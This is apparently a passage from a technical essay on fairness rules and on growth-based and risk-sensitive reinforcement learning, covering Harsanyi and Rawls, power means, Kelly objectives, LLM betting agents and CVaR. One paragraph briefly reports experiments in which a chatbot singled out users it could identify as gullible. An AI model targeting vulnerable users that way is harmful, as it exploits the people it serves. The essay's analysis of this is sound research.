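Harsanyi's other examples concern fairness between people. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The drug would return the first to full health. The second also has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Under maximin, the second patient gets the drug because they are worse off. Harsanyi objected that the rule puts any improvement for the worst-off person, however trivial, ahead of everyone else's most important interests.

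In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) argued that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and gave reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. This distinction resolves the Chicago job example but not the antibiotic example. Rawls's reply to the latter was that his principle applies to a society's institutions, not to a doctor's patients. Harsanyi was not persuaded, because a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people.

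Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake. Harsanyi used equal probabilities to express impersonality, while Rawls excluded probabilities to represent autonomy and reciprocity. If Moehler is right, a designer cannot use a theorem to choose between them. But Rawls's conditions give only limited support for using maximin in a chatbot, because its developer is not designing a society and can usually estimate, at least roughly, how often users come to harm. His condition about intolerable outcomes does apply when bad advice could lead to a user's death.

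### Extra weight for people who are worse off

Between these positions lies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Priority View. According to Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, benefits to people matter more the worse off those people are, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a small one to someone worse off. He illustrates the choice with a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent of two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability, must decide where to live:

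| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Move to the suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian would choose the suburb, and someone using maximin would choose the city. A prioritarian could choose either, depending on how much extra weight they give the disabled child's single unit. Parfit accepts that this is a matter of judgement.

He distinguishes giving priority to the worse-off from believing that inequality is bad in itself. Anyone who believes the latter must accept that a disaster would be an improvement in one respect if it made the better-off as badly off as everyone else and helped nobody. Prioritarians avoid this conclusion because they care about how badly off people are, not about the gap between them. By their standard, making a chatbot worse for its satisfied users has no value unless somebody else benefits.

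In *Relative Priority*, Buchak instead bases the extra weight on a person's position relative to others. One rule with such weights is the Gini welfare function, which ranks people from worst-off to best-off and reduces the weight by the same amount at each step. With three people, the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. With 100, the worst-off person has a weight of only 1.99%, just under twice an equal share.

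### From the average to the minimum

Economists often use power functions to set the strength of priority. If everyone's welfare $u_i$ is positive, the power mean is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$, the power mean is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean, $(u_1u_2\cdots u_n)^{1/n}$, or Nash welfare, as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. In Nagel's case, the average and the geometric mean both favour the suburb, while $p=-1$ narrowly favours the city.

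Suppose policy A gives 99 users a welfare of 10 and one user 0.1, while policy B gives all 100 users 9.6. A's score in the table is the welfare level that would be as good as policy A if every user had it, so B is better whenever A's score is below 9.6.

| Rule | Score of A | Better policy if B gives 9.6 | Better policy if B gives 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($p=1$) | 9.90 | A | A |
| $p=\tfrac12$ | 9.82 | A | A |
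| Geometric mean ($p\to0$) | 9.55 | B | A |
| $p=-1$ | 5.03 | B | B |
| Minimum ($p\to-\infty$) | 0.1 | B | B |

The geometric mean ranks policy A below a uniform welfare level of 9.6 but above one of 9.5, because it depends on the sum of the logarithms of users' welfare. Compared with 9.6, policy A raises the log welfare of each of the 99 users by about 0.041, or 4.04 in total, and lowers the hundredth user's by 4.56. Compared with 9.5, the 99 gain 5.08 in total and the hundredth loses 4.55. A designer who maximises average log welfare can therefore still accept one person's ruin in exchange for a gain of about 5% for everyone else.

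With more users, smaller gains to the rest can outweigh one user's ruin. If one user in a million has 0.1 and the rest have 10, the geometric mean is about 9.99995, so the rule allows that user's ruin rather than lower everyone to 9.9999. Even at $p=-1$ the score is 9.999. Any finite exponent eventually permits one person's ruin for tiny gains to enough others. Maximising the minimum never does, but it would also replace policy A with one that gave all 100 users 0.11, which is a version of Harsanyi's complaint. A designer who dislikes both results could require a minimum level for every user and maximise the average among the policies that provide it.

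A welfare of zero needs separate treatment because one user at zero makes both the geometric mean and the minimum zero, and neither changes if 50 more users fall to zero. Rawls's remedy for ties was to compare the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on, which makes ruining one user better than ruining 51.

### A risk for everyone or certain ruin for one person

A designer may know how many users a policy will harm without knowing which ones. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case against Harsanyi. If two people want something that only one can have, tossing a coin for it produces the same total utility as giving it to the first person. So Harsanyi's observer is indifferent, but Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

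The harm in policy A could likewise fall on one known person, or on someone whom a lottery picks from the 100. A third possibility is a 1% chance that all 100 users are harmed together, as might happen with a faulty update. Average expected welfare is 9.90 in every case. The geometric mean can separate them, but the result depends on whether the designer applies it to people's prospects or to their results:

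| Who comes to harm | Geometric mean of each user's expected welfare | Expected geometric mean of the results |
|---|---|---|
| One known user, for certain | 9.55 | 9.55 |
| One user, picked by lottery | 9.90 | 9.55 |
| All 100 users, with a 1% chance | 9.90 | 9.90 |

Economists call the first approach *ex ante*, because it is based on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and the second *ex post*. The ex ante approach treats the lottery like the shared risk, since each user faces a 1% risk in both, while the ex post approach treats it like the known victim, since one person in 100 ends up ruined in both.

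One argument for judging prospects is that it respects what people want for themselves. Mongin and Pivato describe a coin toss that gives one person a utility of 81 and the other 9, and a second toss that gives one person 64 and the other 25. Each person has an expected utility of 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But an observer who adds the square roots of their utilities scores the first toss at 12 and the second at 13, and so overrules both people for the sake of equality.

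Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends judging by results. An evaluator who knows how the coin will land sees one winner and one loser, just as if somebody had handed over the prize directly, and an impartial evaluator doesn't care which person is which. We don't know who will lose, but Fleurbaey argues that this is irrelevant, so we should reach the same judgement. The argument covers only risks whose overall result we can predict, such as one victim in 100. It doesn't apply to the faulty update, where we don't even know how many victims there will be.

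Judging by prospects can also lead to inconsistent decisions. If tossing a coin is fairer than naming a winner, then once the coin has landed, tossing it again seems fairer than accepting the result. Some theorists avoid this by counting the earlier toss as part of the situation.

Fleurbaey accepts that it matters how someone came to be the victim. Giving a prize to Ann because she is related to the king's butler is worse than tossing a coin, but giving it to her because she won an earlier toss may be just as good. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot singled out users it could identify as gullible. Before release, a developer might have described this as a 2% risk to a randomly selected user. But selecting users for their gullibility is nothing like a fair lottery, so the developer could not use Diamond's reason for preferring equal risks as an excuse.

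Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that the shared risk, a 1% chance of 100 deaths, is better than the lottery, in which one person is certain to die, because the shared risk avoids inequality. But many people also want to avoid catastrophes, and would rather accept one certain death than a 50% chance of two. They might therefore prefer the lottery. The ex post geometric mean ranks the shared risk higher, so a designer who worries about faults that reach every user at once has to add that concern separately.

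The choice also affects how a developer spends its safety budget. Suppose it can either help a few users it knows are in serious danger or slightly reduce a risk to millions, and reducing the risk would prevent more deaths. A developer that judges by results would reduce the risk, but one that judges by prospects might help the known users, because their prospects are by far the worst.

Some economists combine the approaches. Giving each column of the table half the weight produces scores of 9.55, 9.73 and 9.90, which puts the lottery between the other two cases. But such mixtures can have faults from both approaches. In 2010, in work that Mongin and Pivato summarise, Fleurbaey kept the expected value of the results but let people's own preferences decide when there is no risk or when everyone faces the same fate. His rule still treats the lottery and the known victim as equally bad, so it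 doesn't resolve Diamond's objection.

### What the designer has to measure

All these rules require some comparison between people, but the kind of comparison differs. As Mongin and Pivato note, a sum requires differences in utility to be comparable across people, while maximin requires levels of utility to be comparable.

| Rule | What the designer must be able to compare | Changes of scale that don't affect the ranking |
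|---|---|---|
| Average | The size of different people's gains and losses | Adding a different constant to each person's scores |
| Minimum | Who is worse off than whom | Any increasing transformation, if it is the same for everyone |
| Geometric mean | Percentage changes, measured from a meaningful zero | Multiplying each person's scores by a different positive number |
| Other power means | Both levels and gains, measured from a meaningful zero | Multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number |

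The geometric mean is very sensitive to the zero in the example. If we add 1 to every score, policy A has a geometric mean of 10.75 and policy B has 10.6, so A now ranks higher.

Preference data seldom contain this information. A reward model's training loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so the scores have no meaningful zero and can't show whether a user with one prompt is worse off than a user with another. Differences between scores are also hard to compare across prompts. Suppose one person asks for a limerick and another asks about chest pain. If people choose the better of two answers equally often in each case, the reward model learns the same difference for both, even though a bad answer could kill the second person.

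Harsanyi thought comparisons between people were difficult but unavoidable. Parents and public officials make them whenever they decide who needs help most. He proposed imagining oneself in another person's position with that person's tastes, on the assumption that the same psychological laws govern everyone. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can fully adopt the preferences of a very different person. A designer can at least supplement preference data with evidence about what happened to users, such as whether they lost money or missed medical treatment. The resulting scale would be rough, but it could still distinguish a ruined user from a mildly dissatisfied one.

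## Training an agent for growth along one trajectory

If a designer wants an agent to maximise long-run growth and knows how the rewards compound, only the reward has to change, as when the coin player trains on log wealth. Designers usually don't know the dynamics that well, so researchers have tried estimating the right reward transformation from data, adding an estimate of growth to the objective, and changing the training episodes but not the reward.

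### Learning the transformation

Peters and Adamou derive an ergodicity transformation from known dynamics. Baumann and colleagues estimate one from a record of past returns. Write $R_t$ for the return so far, which in the coin toss is the player's wealth. They want a function $h$ that satisfies

$$h(R_{t+1})-h(R_t)=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are constants and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. Each step then adds the same amount on average, with noise of the same size, however high the return already is.

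It is hard to confirm from real data that increments are independent and follow the same distribution, so Baumann and colleagues settle for constant variance. If $v(u)$ is the variance of the next reward when the return stands at $u$, the function that evens out the variance is

$$h(x)=\int^{x}\frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}.$$

This function is steep where rewards vary little and shallow where they vary a lot. In the coin toss, a player who stakes their full wealth $u$ gains $0.5u$ or loses $0.4u$, so the standard deviation is $0.45u$ and the integral gives $\ln(x)/0.45$, which is the logarithm again up to a constant factor. If the player bets fixed amounts, $v$ is constant and $h$ is a straight line.

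The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run a policy and record the return after every step.
2. Plot the logarithm of each squared reward against the return at that point, and fit a smooth curve.
3. Exponentiate the curve to estimate $v(u)$, then integrate $1/\sqrt{v(u)}$ to get $h$.
4. Train the agent on the increments $h(R_{t+1})-h(R_t)$.

The method uses the squared reward instead of the variance because the average reward may change with the return. In the coin toss this makes almost no difference (the mean squared reward is $0.205u^2$ and the variance is $0.2025u^2$). The published pseudocode omits the reciprocal square root, so anyone reproducing the method will need to work from the definition.

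Baumann and colleagues tried this in their coin-toss experiment, using PPO with default settings. Each agent trained for 100,000 episodes and then played 100 test runs of 1,000 rounds each.

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in the learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

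The mean of 115 over 100 tests is far below the 48,010 that the same policy averaged over a million runs. A single run that finished with 48 billion would produce that higher average even if the other 999,999 players lost everything, and a one-in-a-million run has only a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in 100 tests. PPO's 100,000 training episodes do include some large windfalls, which are big enough to train it to bet heavily.

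The agent trained on log wealth also missed its target, though less badly. Its results were close to those of a constant 10% stake, which would give a median of about 5,400 and a mean of about 14,700. The Kelly stake of 25% would give a median of about 50,000. The last row doesn't show that a learned transformation beats the logarithm, because results vary between training runs and agents trained on transformed returns sometimes learn never to bet. Baumann and colleagues got that outcome every time they used a risk-averse exponential transformation, which is common in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning.

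The definition leaves the scale of $h$ open, so a designer who refits $h$ has to hold its scale fixed. The open scale is harmless if the designer fits $h$ once, as Baumann and colleagues did for the coin toss, using a single trajectory at the full stake. In other environments they refit it after every episode, because the right transformation may depend on the policy. If we refit the formula for each stake $\alpha$ in the coin toss, it gives $\ln(x)/(0.45\alpha)$, and the average increment becomes the growth rate divided by $0.45\alpha$. A 1% stake then scores about twice as much as Kelly's 25%, although wealth grows far more slowly at 1%.

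### Cart-pole and reacher

To test the method on standard benchmarks, Baumann and colleagues built it into REINFORCE. This algorithm plays a whole episode before updating the policy, so it provides the complete trajectory that the transformation needs. They compared the modified version with ordinary REINFORCE over five training runs, and changed the physics between training and testing to see how well each policy performed under different conditions.

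In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Training used a pole of length 0.5 and episodes of 100 steps, and testing used a pole of length 1 and episodes of 200 steps. The transformed version came only slightly closer to the maximum score of 200 than ordinary REINFORCE did. In the reacher task, a jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. When the length of one link was increased from 1 to 1.5, the transformed version still worked, while ordinary REINFORCE fell to nearly the minimum score.

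I doubt ergodicity explains much of this. A balanced pole earns one point per step, so while it stays up the rewards are constant and the definition yields a linear function, which changes only the scale. The reacher result is more striking, but the arm's rewards don't compound either. A plausible explanation is that progress slows as the tip nears the target, and a function that is steep where rewards vary little gives those fine movements more weight. Baumann and colleagues themselves suggest that transformed returns may be easier for gradient-based algorithms to optimise.

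The transformation deals with compounding but not with absorbing states, such as the destruction of the delivery robot. On the direct route, a working robot earns 90 points with probability 99% and nothing otherwise, however many points it already has. The variance doesn't depend on the return, so $h$ is again a straight line, and the agent trains on essentially the same rewards as before. A destroyed robot earns zero from then on, and the algorithm can't take the logarithm of zero.

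The transformation also depends only on the return, so two robots with the same return get the same transformation, even if one is on an empty street and the other is surrounded by a crowd.

### Adding growth to the objective

An agent that updates its policy continually can't wait for a full trajectory. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, therefore keep the ordinary reward and add a term for growth:

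$$\max_\pi\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]+\lambda\,G_\infty^\pi.$$

Here $G_\infty^\pi$ is the long-run growth rate under the policy, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets its weight.

When returns multiply, the growth factor per step is the geometric mean of the factors along the trajectory, $(R_{T+k}/R_T)^{1/k}$ over $k$ steps. This breaks down in ordinary reinforcement learning, because returns can be negative and the ratio of two negative returns is positive even when things are getting worse. Sheng and Baumann replace it with a "modified geometric mean". They add up the rewards in a window of $N$ steps and take the $N$th root, keeping the sign:

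$$\hat R_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\cdots+r_{t+N-1},\qquad \hat G_t=\operatorname{sgn}(\hat R_t)\,|\hat R_t|^{1/N}.$$

They use this inside Q-learning, which estimates for each state and action a Q-value, the total the agent can expect from there on. After each window, the estimate moves towards

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\lambda(1-\gamma^N)\hat G_t+\gamma^N\max_{a}Q(s_{t+N},a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma^N$ keeps the growth term from piling up as the agent adds it again and again.

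Despite its name, $\hat G_t$ isn't a growth rate. With $N=2$, a player who wins two full-stake tosses starting from 100 gains 125 and scores 11.2. A player who does the same from 10,000 gains 12,500 and scores 112, although their wealth grew at the same rate. The root compresses large totals, which reduces the influence of windfalls. But it also compresses losses. A loss of 10,000 counts only ten times as much as a loss of 100, so the agent might avoid ruin less strongly than before.

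Sheng and Baumann tested two environments:

| | Lunar Lander | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Window $N$ | 2 steps | 5 steps |
| Windows overlap | No | Yes |
| Learner | Deep Q-network | Q-learning on discretised states |
| Settings that beat $\lambda=0$ | Every non-zero $\lambda$ tested | Most values of $\lambda$ |

Both the median and the mean score improved, though the paper shows the scores only as a chart. The reason for the improvement is unclear. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a cart-pole agent keeps its pole up indefinitely, earning one point per step. With $\lambda=0.5$, the expected-return term is 50 and the growth term is about 0.7. The objective is then almost entirely expected return with the rewards halved, and rescaling rewards can itself affect how well an agent trains. Sheng and Baumann also describe cart-pole as relatively ergodic, so a growth term had little to correct.

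In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues report that the method learns a winning strategy in the coin toss. They set $\lambda=1$, which removes expected return, so this experiment doesn't test the mixture.

The theory behind the method assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover a robot that can be destroyed. The algorithm also handles only a finite set of actions, and the designer has to tune both $\lambda$ and $N$ without knowing what values suit the environment.

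### Repeating the bet within an episode

Verbruggen and colleagues make the agent face the same decision several times in each training episode and carry its wealth from one round to the next. They leave the reward and the objective unchanged.

Their simpler experiment is a choice between a safe action, which multiplies wealth by 1.2, and a risky one, which halves it with probability $p$ and doubles it otherwise. The expected factors are equal at the first switching point, $p_E$, where $0.5p+2(1-p)=1.2$, which gives $p_E\approx0.53$. Over many rounds, a share $p$ of the risky choices halve wealth and the rest double it, so the growth rates are equal at the second switching point, $p_T$, where $0.5^{p}\times2^{1-p}=1.2$, which gives $p_T\approx0.37$.

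Between 37% and 53%, the best action depends on which of the two criteria is used. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 deep Q-networks for each setting, each for 10,000 episodes. Networks that made one decision per episode switched actions close to $p_E$. As the number of decisions per episode increased, the switching point moved towards $p_T$.

They then let agents choose how much to invest in an asset that either triples the money or reduces it to a fifth. With an even chance of each, investing everything maximises expected wealth, while the Kelly stake is 37.5%. The agents used an actor-critic method, in which one network proposes the fraction to invest and another estimates the resulting reward. After 100,000 episodes, agents trained on single rounds invested roughly as an expected-value maximiser would, while those trained on up to 20 rounds came close to Kelly's answer. A single agent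 could also learn the right fraction for every probability of winning, but training it took longer and was less stable.

So the agents learned to favour growth, although the objective didn't require it. Each agent's reward was still its final wealth minus its initial wealth. At even odds, investing everything maximises the expected reward over any number of rounds, as in the coin toss. Longer episodes leave this optimum unchanged but make it harder for the agent to find.

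An agent that starts with 10 and invests everything for 20 rounds has an expected final wealth of about 120,000, but a median of 0.06. Episodes with at least 18 wins account for about 87% of the mean, and they happen about once in 5,000 episodes. Between these episodes, thousands of updates push the agent towards smaller stakes. Each rare success has limited influence because Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, restricts how far one unusually large error can move the network.

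The loss function may also contribute. Training on squared errors makes a network predict the mean, while training on absolute errors makes it predict the median. Verbruggen and colleagues used a loss that squares small errors and takes the absolute value of large ones. The errors are mostly small with one decision per episode, but they can be very large once wealth has compounded, which pulls the predictions away from the mean. They don't report a comparison with squared errors throughout, which would show how much of the shift comes from the loss.

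An experiment with PPO supports the sampling explanation. In *An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning*, Baumann trained an agent on the coin toss for 10,000 episodes of 100 tosses, and it lost money in nine of ten test runs. When he trained on 1,000 episodes of 10,000 tosses with the same reward, the agent learned a sensible stake. He warns that adding more episodes moves the agent back towards betting heavily, and that nobody can say in advance how many episodes to use or how long they should be.

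This is worrying in a safety method, because the agent is cautious only as long as it fails to maximise its objective. An agent that has learned how a single round of the coin toss behaves can calculate expected wealth after 1,000 rounds without ever seeing a windfall, even though estimating that mean from samples would take roughly 10⁴¹ runs. A better learner could therefore be more reckless, so if the designer wants growth, it is safer to put growth in the reward.

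### Returns of zero or less

Building growth into the reward usually means taking the logarithm of returns, which is undefined when they are zero or negative. Many robot tasks routinely produce such returns, for instance by penalizing the agent for its distance from a target.

Adding a constant before taking the logarithm is an obvious repair, but it changes the policy. Suppose the designer of the coin toss uses the logarithm of (wealth + 100). A player with 100 now does best in a single round by staking 50%, twice the Kelly stake. This percentage falls towards 25% as the player gets richer, because the constant matters less. It rises as the player gets closer to ruin, and anyone with 33 or less stakes everything.

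Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods have so far worked only in simple environments such as the reacher and Lunar Lander. The problem of zero returns has arisen on a larger scale with language-model agents.

### Language-model agents

In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had language models bet on a simulated season of English Premier League football. The reward after each matchday was the change in log wealth. They ran five models from early 2026 five times each, without training them on this reward. Every model lost money on average. Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything.

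The models identified long-run growth as the goal, and nearly all of them discussed Kelly's formula, but they had trouble applying it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of the Kelly stake but never managed to use it when placing bets, and it eventually put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton by accident.

But the main cause of the losses was poor prediction. If the true probabilities are $p^*$, the bookmaker's odds imply $q$ and the agent bets according to its own estimates $p$, its expected growth per bet is

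$$g=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,q)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p).$$

This is positive only if the agent's estimates are closer to the truth than the bookmaker's, and the bookmaker's margin of about 5% made the task harder. A growth objective determines how much an agent should stake when it has an advantage, but doesn't give it one. In one run, GPT-5.4 identified that it had no advantage and switched to penny bets, which was probably the best available policy.

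Training a model on this reward requires a way to handle bankrupt runs, each of which scores minus infinity. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Avalon-M1*, where they trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine copies. They used a standard objective for most tasks and their own method, Generalised Kelly Policy Optimisation (GKPO), for a subset of long tasks with goals such as maximising wealth.

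The model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces each attempt according to its advantage, a measure of how it compares with the rest of the group. If $R_i$ is the logarithm of final wealth divided by initial wealth in attempt $i$, and there are $K$ attempts, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac1\beta\left[\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta R_j}}-1\right].$$

With $\beta=1$, this compares each attempt's wealth with the group's mean wealth, so training optimizes for expected wealth. As $\beta$ approaches 0, it becomes the difference between the attempt's log wealth and the group's average, which is Kelly's criterion. Zarov and colleagues chose $\beta=0.2582$, which gives a ruined attempt an advantage of $-1/\beta$, or about −3.9, instead of minus infinity.

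This shows that growth-based training can be used on large language models, but it doesn't yet show how much the training helps. The model's benchmark scores reflect the whole training recipe, which used GKPO for only some of the tasks.

The finite penalty also has a drawback. Maximising this objective amounts to maximising the expected value of wealth raised to the power 0.2582, which in the coin toss means staking about 34%, more than Kelly would. The agent also no longer rejects every bet that risks ruin. It would accept a 1% chance of losing everything in exchange for a gain of just over 4% the rest of the time.

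## Training an agent with risk measures, worst-case criteria and limits on ruin

Maximising growth makes sense only when rewards compound. In other tasks, a designer who worries about bad runs can replace the expected return with a risk measure. A risk measure reduces the distribution of returns to one number and gives bad returns more weight than the mean does. Alternatively, the designer can keep the expected return as the objective and limit how often the agent may be ruined.

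### Five criteria and one choice

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. A yields 100 with probability 0.95, nothing with probability 0.04 and −1,000 with probability 0.01, for a mean of 85. B always yields 80. An agent that maximises expected return chooses A.

A mean-variance objective subtracts a penalty for spread:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

A's variance is 12,275, so B is better once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.0004. But variance penalizes outcomes above the mean as well as those below it. With $\lambda=0.03$, a free lottery ticket that pays 0 or 100 with equal probability scores 50 − 75 = −25, so the agent turns it down even though it cannot lose.

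Another approach gives each return the exponential utility $-e^{-\beta R}$. Converting the expected utility back into units of return produces the entropic risk measure:

$$\rho_\beta(R)=-\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big].$$

For A with $\beta=0.001$, the expectation is $0.95e^{-0.1}+0.04+0.01e\approx0.927$, which gives a score of 76, so the agent chooses B. With $\beta=0.0001$, A scores 84.4 and the agent chooses A. The choice changes at $\beta\approx0.00064$. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) states that the measure approaches the mean as $\beta$ falls to zero and the worst outcome as $\beta$ grows without limit. The right $\beta$ depends on the size of the stakes. If every payment were ten times as large, the agent with $\beta=0.0001$ would switch to B.

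Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. If $q_u$ is the return at the $u$-th quantile, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_u\,du.$$

The worst 5% of A's outcomes are the 1% that pay −1,000 and the 4% that pay nothing, so its CVaR at 5% is (0.01 × −1,000)/0.05 = −200. CVaR favours B at every $\alpha$ below 75%. The quantile $q_\alpha$ alone, known as value at risk, is a weaker safeguard. At 3% it is 0 for A, and it would still be 0 if the loss were a million. Luo and Delage (2026) reject it as an objective for this reason in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*.

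Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR by giving every quantile a weight:

$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi(R)=\int_0^1 \phi(u)\,q_u\,du,$$

where the weights $\phi(u)$ add up to 1 and never increase as outcomes get better. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, point out that any such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, so a designer can combine the mean with a little concern for the tail.

The robust worst case starts from a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions that the designer thinks possible, and takes the lowest expected return among them:

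$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[R].$$

If $\mathcal{Q}$ allows every possible set of probabilities, this is the worst outcome. CVaR is the same criterion with a smaller $\mathcal{Q}$. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe an opponent who may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 5\%$ the limit is 20, so the opponent can raise the chance of −1,000 from 1% to 20% and the chance of 0 from 4% to 80%, which again gives an average of −200. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) applies CVaR to uncertainty about the model itself, by averaging over the worst fraction of the models that might be true.

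| Criterion | Score of A | Better option, if B scores 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | A |
| Mean-variance, $\lambda=0.001$ | 72.7 | B |
| Entropic, $\beta=0.0001$ | 84.4 | A |
| Entropic, $\beta=0.001$ | 76.0 | B |
| CVaR at 5% | −200 | B |
| Spectral: 98% mean, 2% CVaR at 5% | 79.3 | B |
| Worst outcome | −1,000 | B |

A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions, which Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) list in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*. Stated for returns, the first is that an option that returns at least as much as another in every case never scores lower. The second is that adding a fixed amount to every return raises the score by that amount, and the third is that doubling every return doubles the score. The fourth is that a blend of two options scores at least as high as the same blend of their scores. CVaR, spectral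 measures and the worst case meet all four. Mean-variance fails the first, as the lottery ticket shows, and the entropic measure fails the third.

### Plans that change halfway

An agent acts in steps, and a plan that looks best at the start may look wrong later. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of receiving 200 and stopping. Otherwise it must choose between A and B. The designer wants the plan with the best CVaR at 5%.

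The worst 5% of runs are exactly those in which the agent faces the choice, because A and B always yield less than 200. CVaR averages the outcomes of those runs, so planning to choose A scores 85 and planning to choose B scores 80, which makes A the best plan. But if the agent faces the choice and recalculates its CVaR at 5% from that point, A scores −200 and B scores 80, so it abandons the plan and chooses B.

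A time-consistent criterion never causes such a reversal. In Ruszczyński and Zhang's definition, if two plans have the same immediate result and one is at least as good from the next step onwards, whatever happens, it must be at least as good at the start. CVaR violates this condition because it ranks A above B at the start, even though after the first step B is no worse than A if the agent has received 200 and better if it has not.

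Whether the switch is a mistake depends on whose outcome matters. Keeping to A gives the better average over the worst 5% of runs, so someone who owns many such agents and wants to protect that average should insist on it. A person in one of the bad runs has already been unlucky and now faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000. CVaR is also an ensemble average, but over only the bad runs.

The CVaR in this example is static, which means that the designer measures it once, on the whole return. Nested risk applies the measure again at every step:

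$$r_0+\rho\big(r_1+\rho(r_2+\cdots)\big).$$

In the example, the agent first scores the choice, where B gets 80 and the alternative gets −200. It then calculates the CVaR of a 95% chance of 200 and a 5% chance of 80, which is 80. It plans from the start to choose B, and it still chooses B when it reaches the choice. Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a proof that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form.

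Nested scores are hard to interpret. Planning A's nested score of −200 is the average over the worst 0.25% of runs, because the calculation takes the worst 5% of the worst 5%. With more steps, it can concentrate on even rarer runs. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, warn that nested measures often make agents too cautious and need not match the tail of the total return. Learning them can also take a lot of computation. Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a measure that takes little computation because it uses the worse of two sampled next states, but their proven bound on the method's learning losses doubles with every step added to the horizon.

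Some designers avoid choosing between static and nested risk by training an agent to predict the whole distribution of returns and then pick the action with the best CVaR in each state. Moghimi and Ku caution that the resulting policy optimises neither kind of risk, because its choices in different states are inconsistent with each other.

Zhang and Godin (2026) compared static and nested CVaR in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*. Their agents traded daily to offset the risk of a one-year option on several assets. Static CVaR gave the lowest risk in the final result. Nested CVaR gave lower risk over shorter horizons, and the risk fell steadily as maturity approached, whereas it rose under the static policy. A trader who may have to close the position early therefore has reason to prefer nested CVaR.

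The entropic measure avoids the conflict. If an agent has already earned $x$ and may earn $y$ more, then $e^{-\beta(x+y)}=e^{-\beta x}e^{-\beta y}$. Past earnings multiply every remaining option's expectation by the same factor, and branches that did not happen add the same amount to each expectation, so neither changes the ranking. With $\beta=0.001$, the agent in the example plans to choose B (193.6 against 193.4 for A) and still prefers B when the choice arises (80 against 76).

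According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that the mean and the entropic measure are the only relevant risk measures that depend solely on the distribution of returns and give the same answer whether the designer applies them once or in stages. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) adds that the entropic measure's $\beta$ must stay constant over time. According to *RASR* (2022), if doubling the returns must also double the measure, only the mean and the minimum remain among convex risk measures.

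Discounting can bring the conflict back, because it shrinks later payments and the entropic measure is sensitive to scale. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent with $\beta=0.001$ evaluates a choice 100 steps ahead as if $\beta$ were about 0.00037, and plans to choose A. If it still uses 0.001 when it reaches that choice, it chooses B. The designer can prevent this by multiplying $\beta$ by the discount factor at every step.

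### Keeping to the original plan

A designer who wants static CVaR needs an agent that carries out its original plan. In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott found a way to train one, using another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a target, and the expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of it. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise this average shortfall, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem once the state includes how much the agent has earned so far. The designer then searches for the best target.

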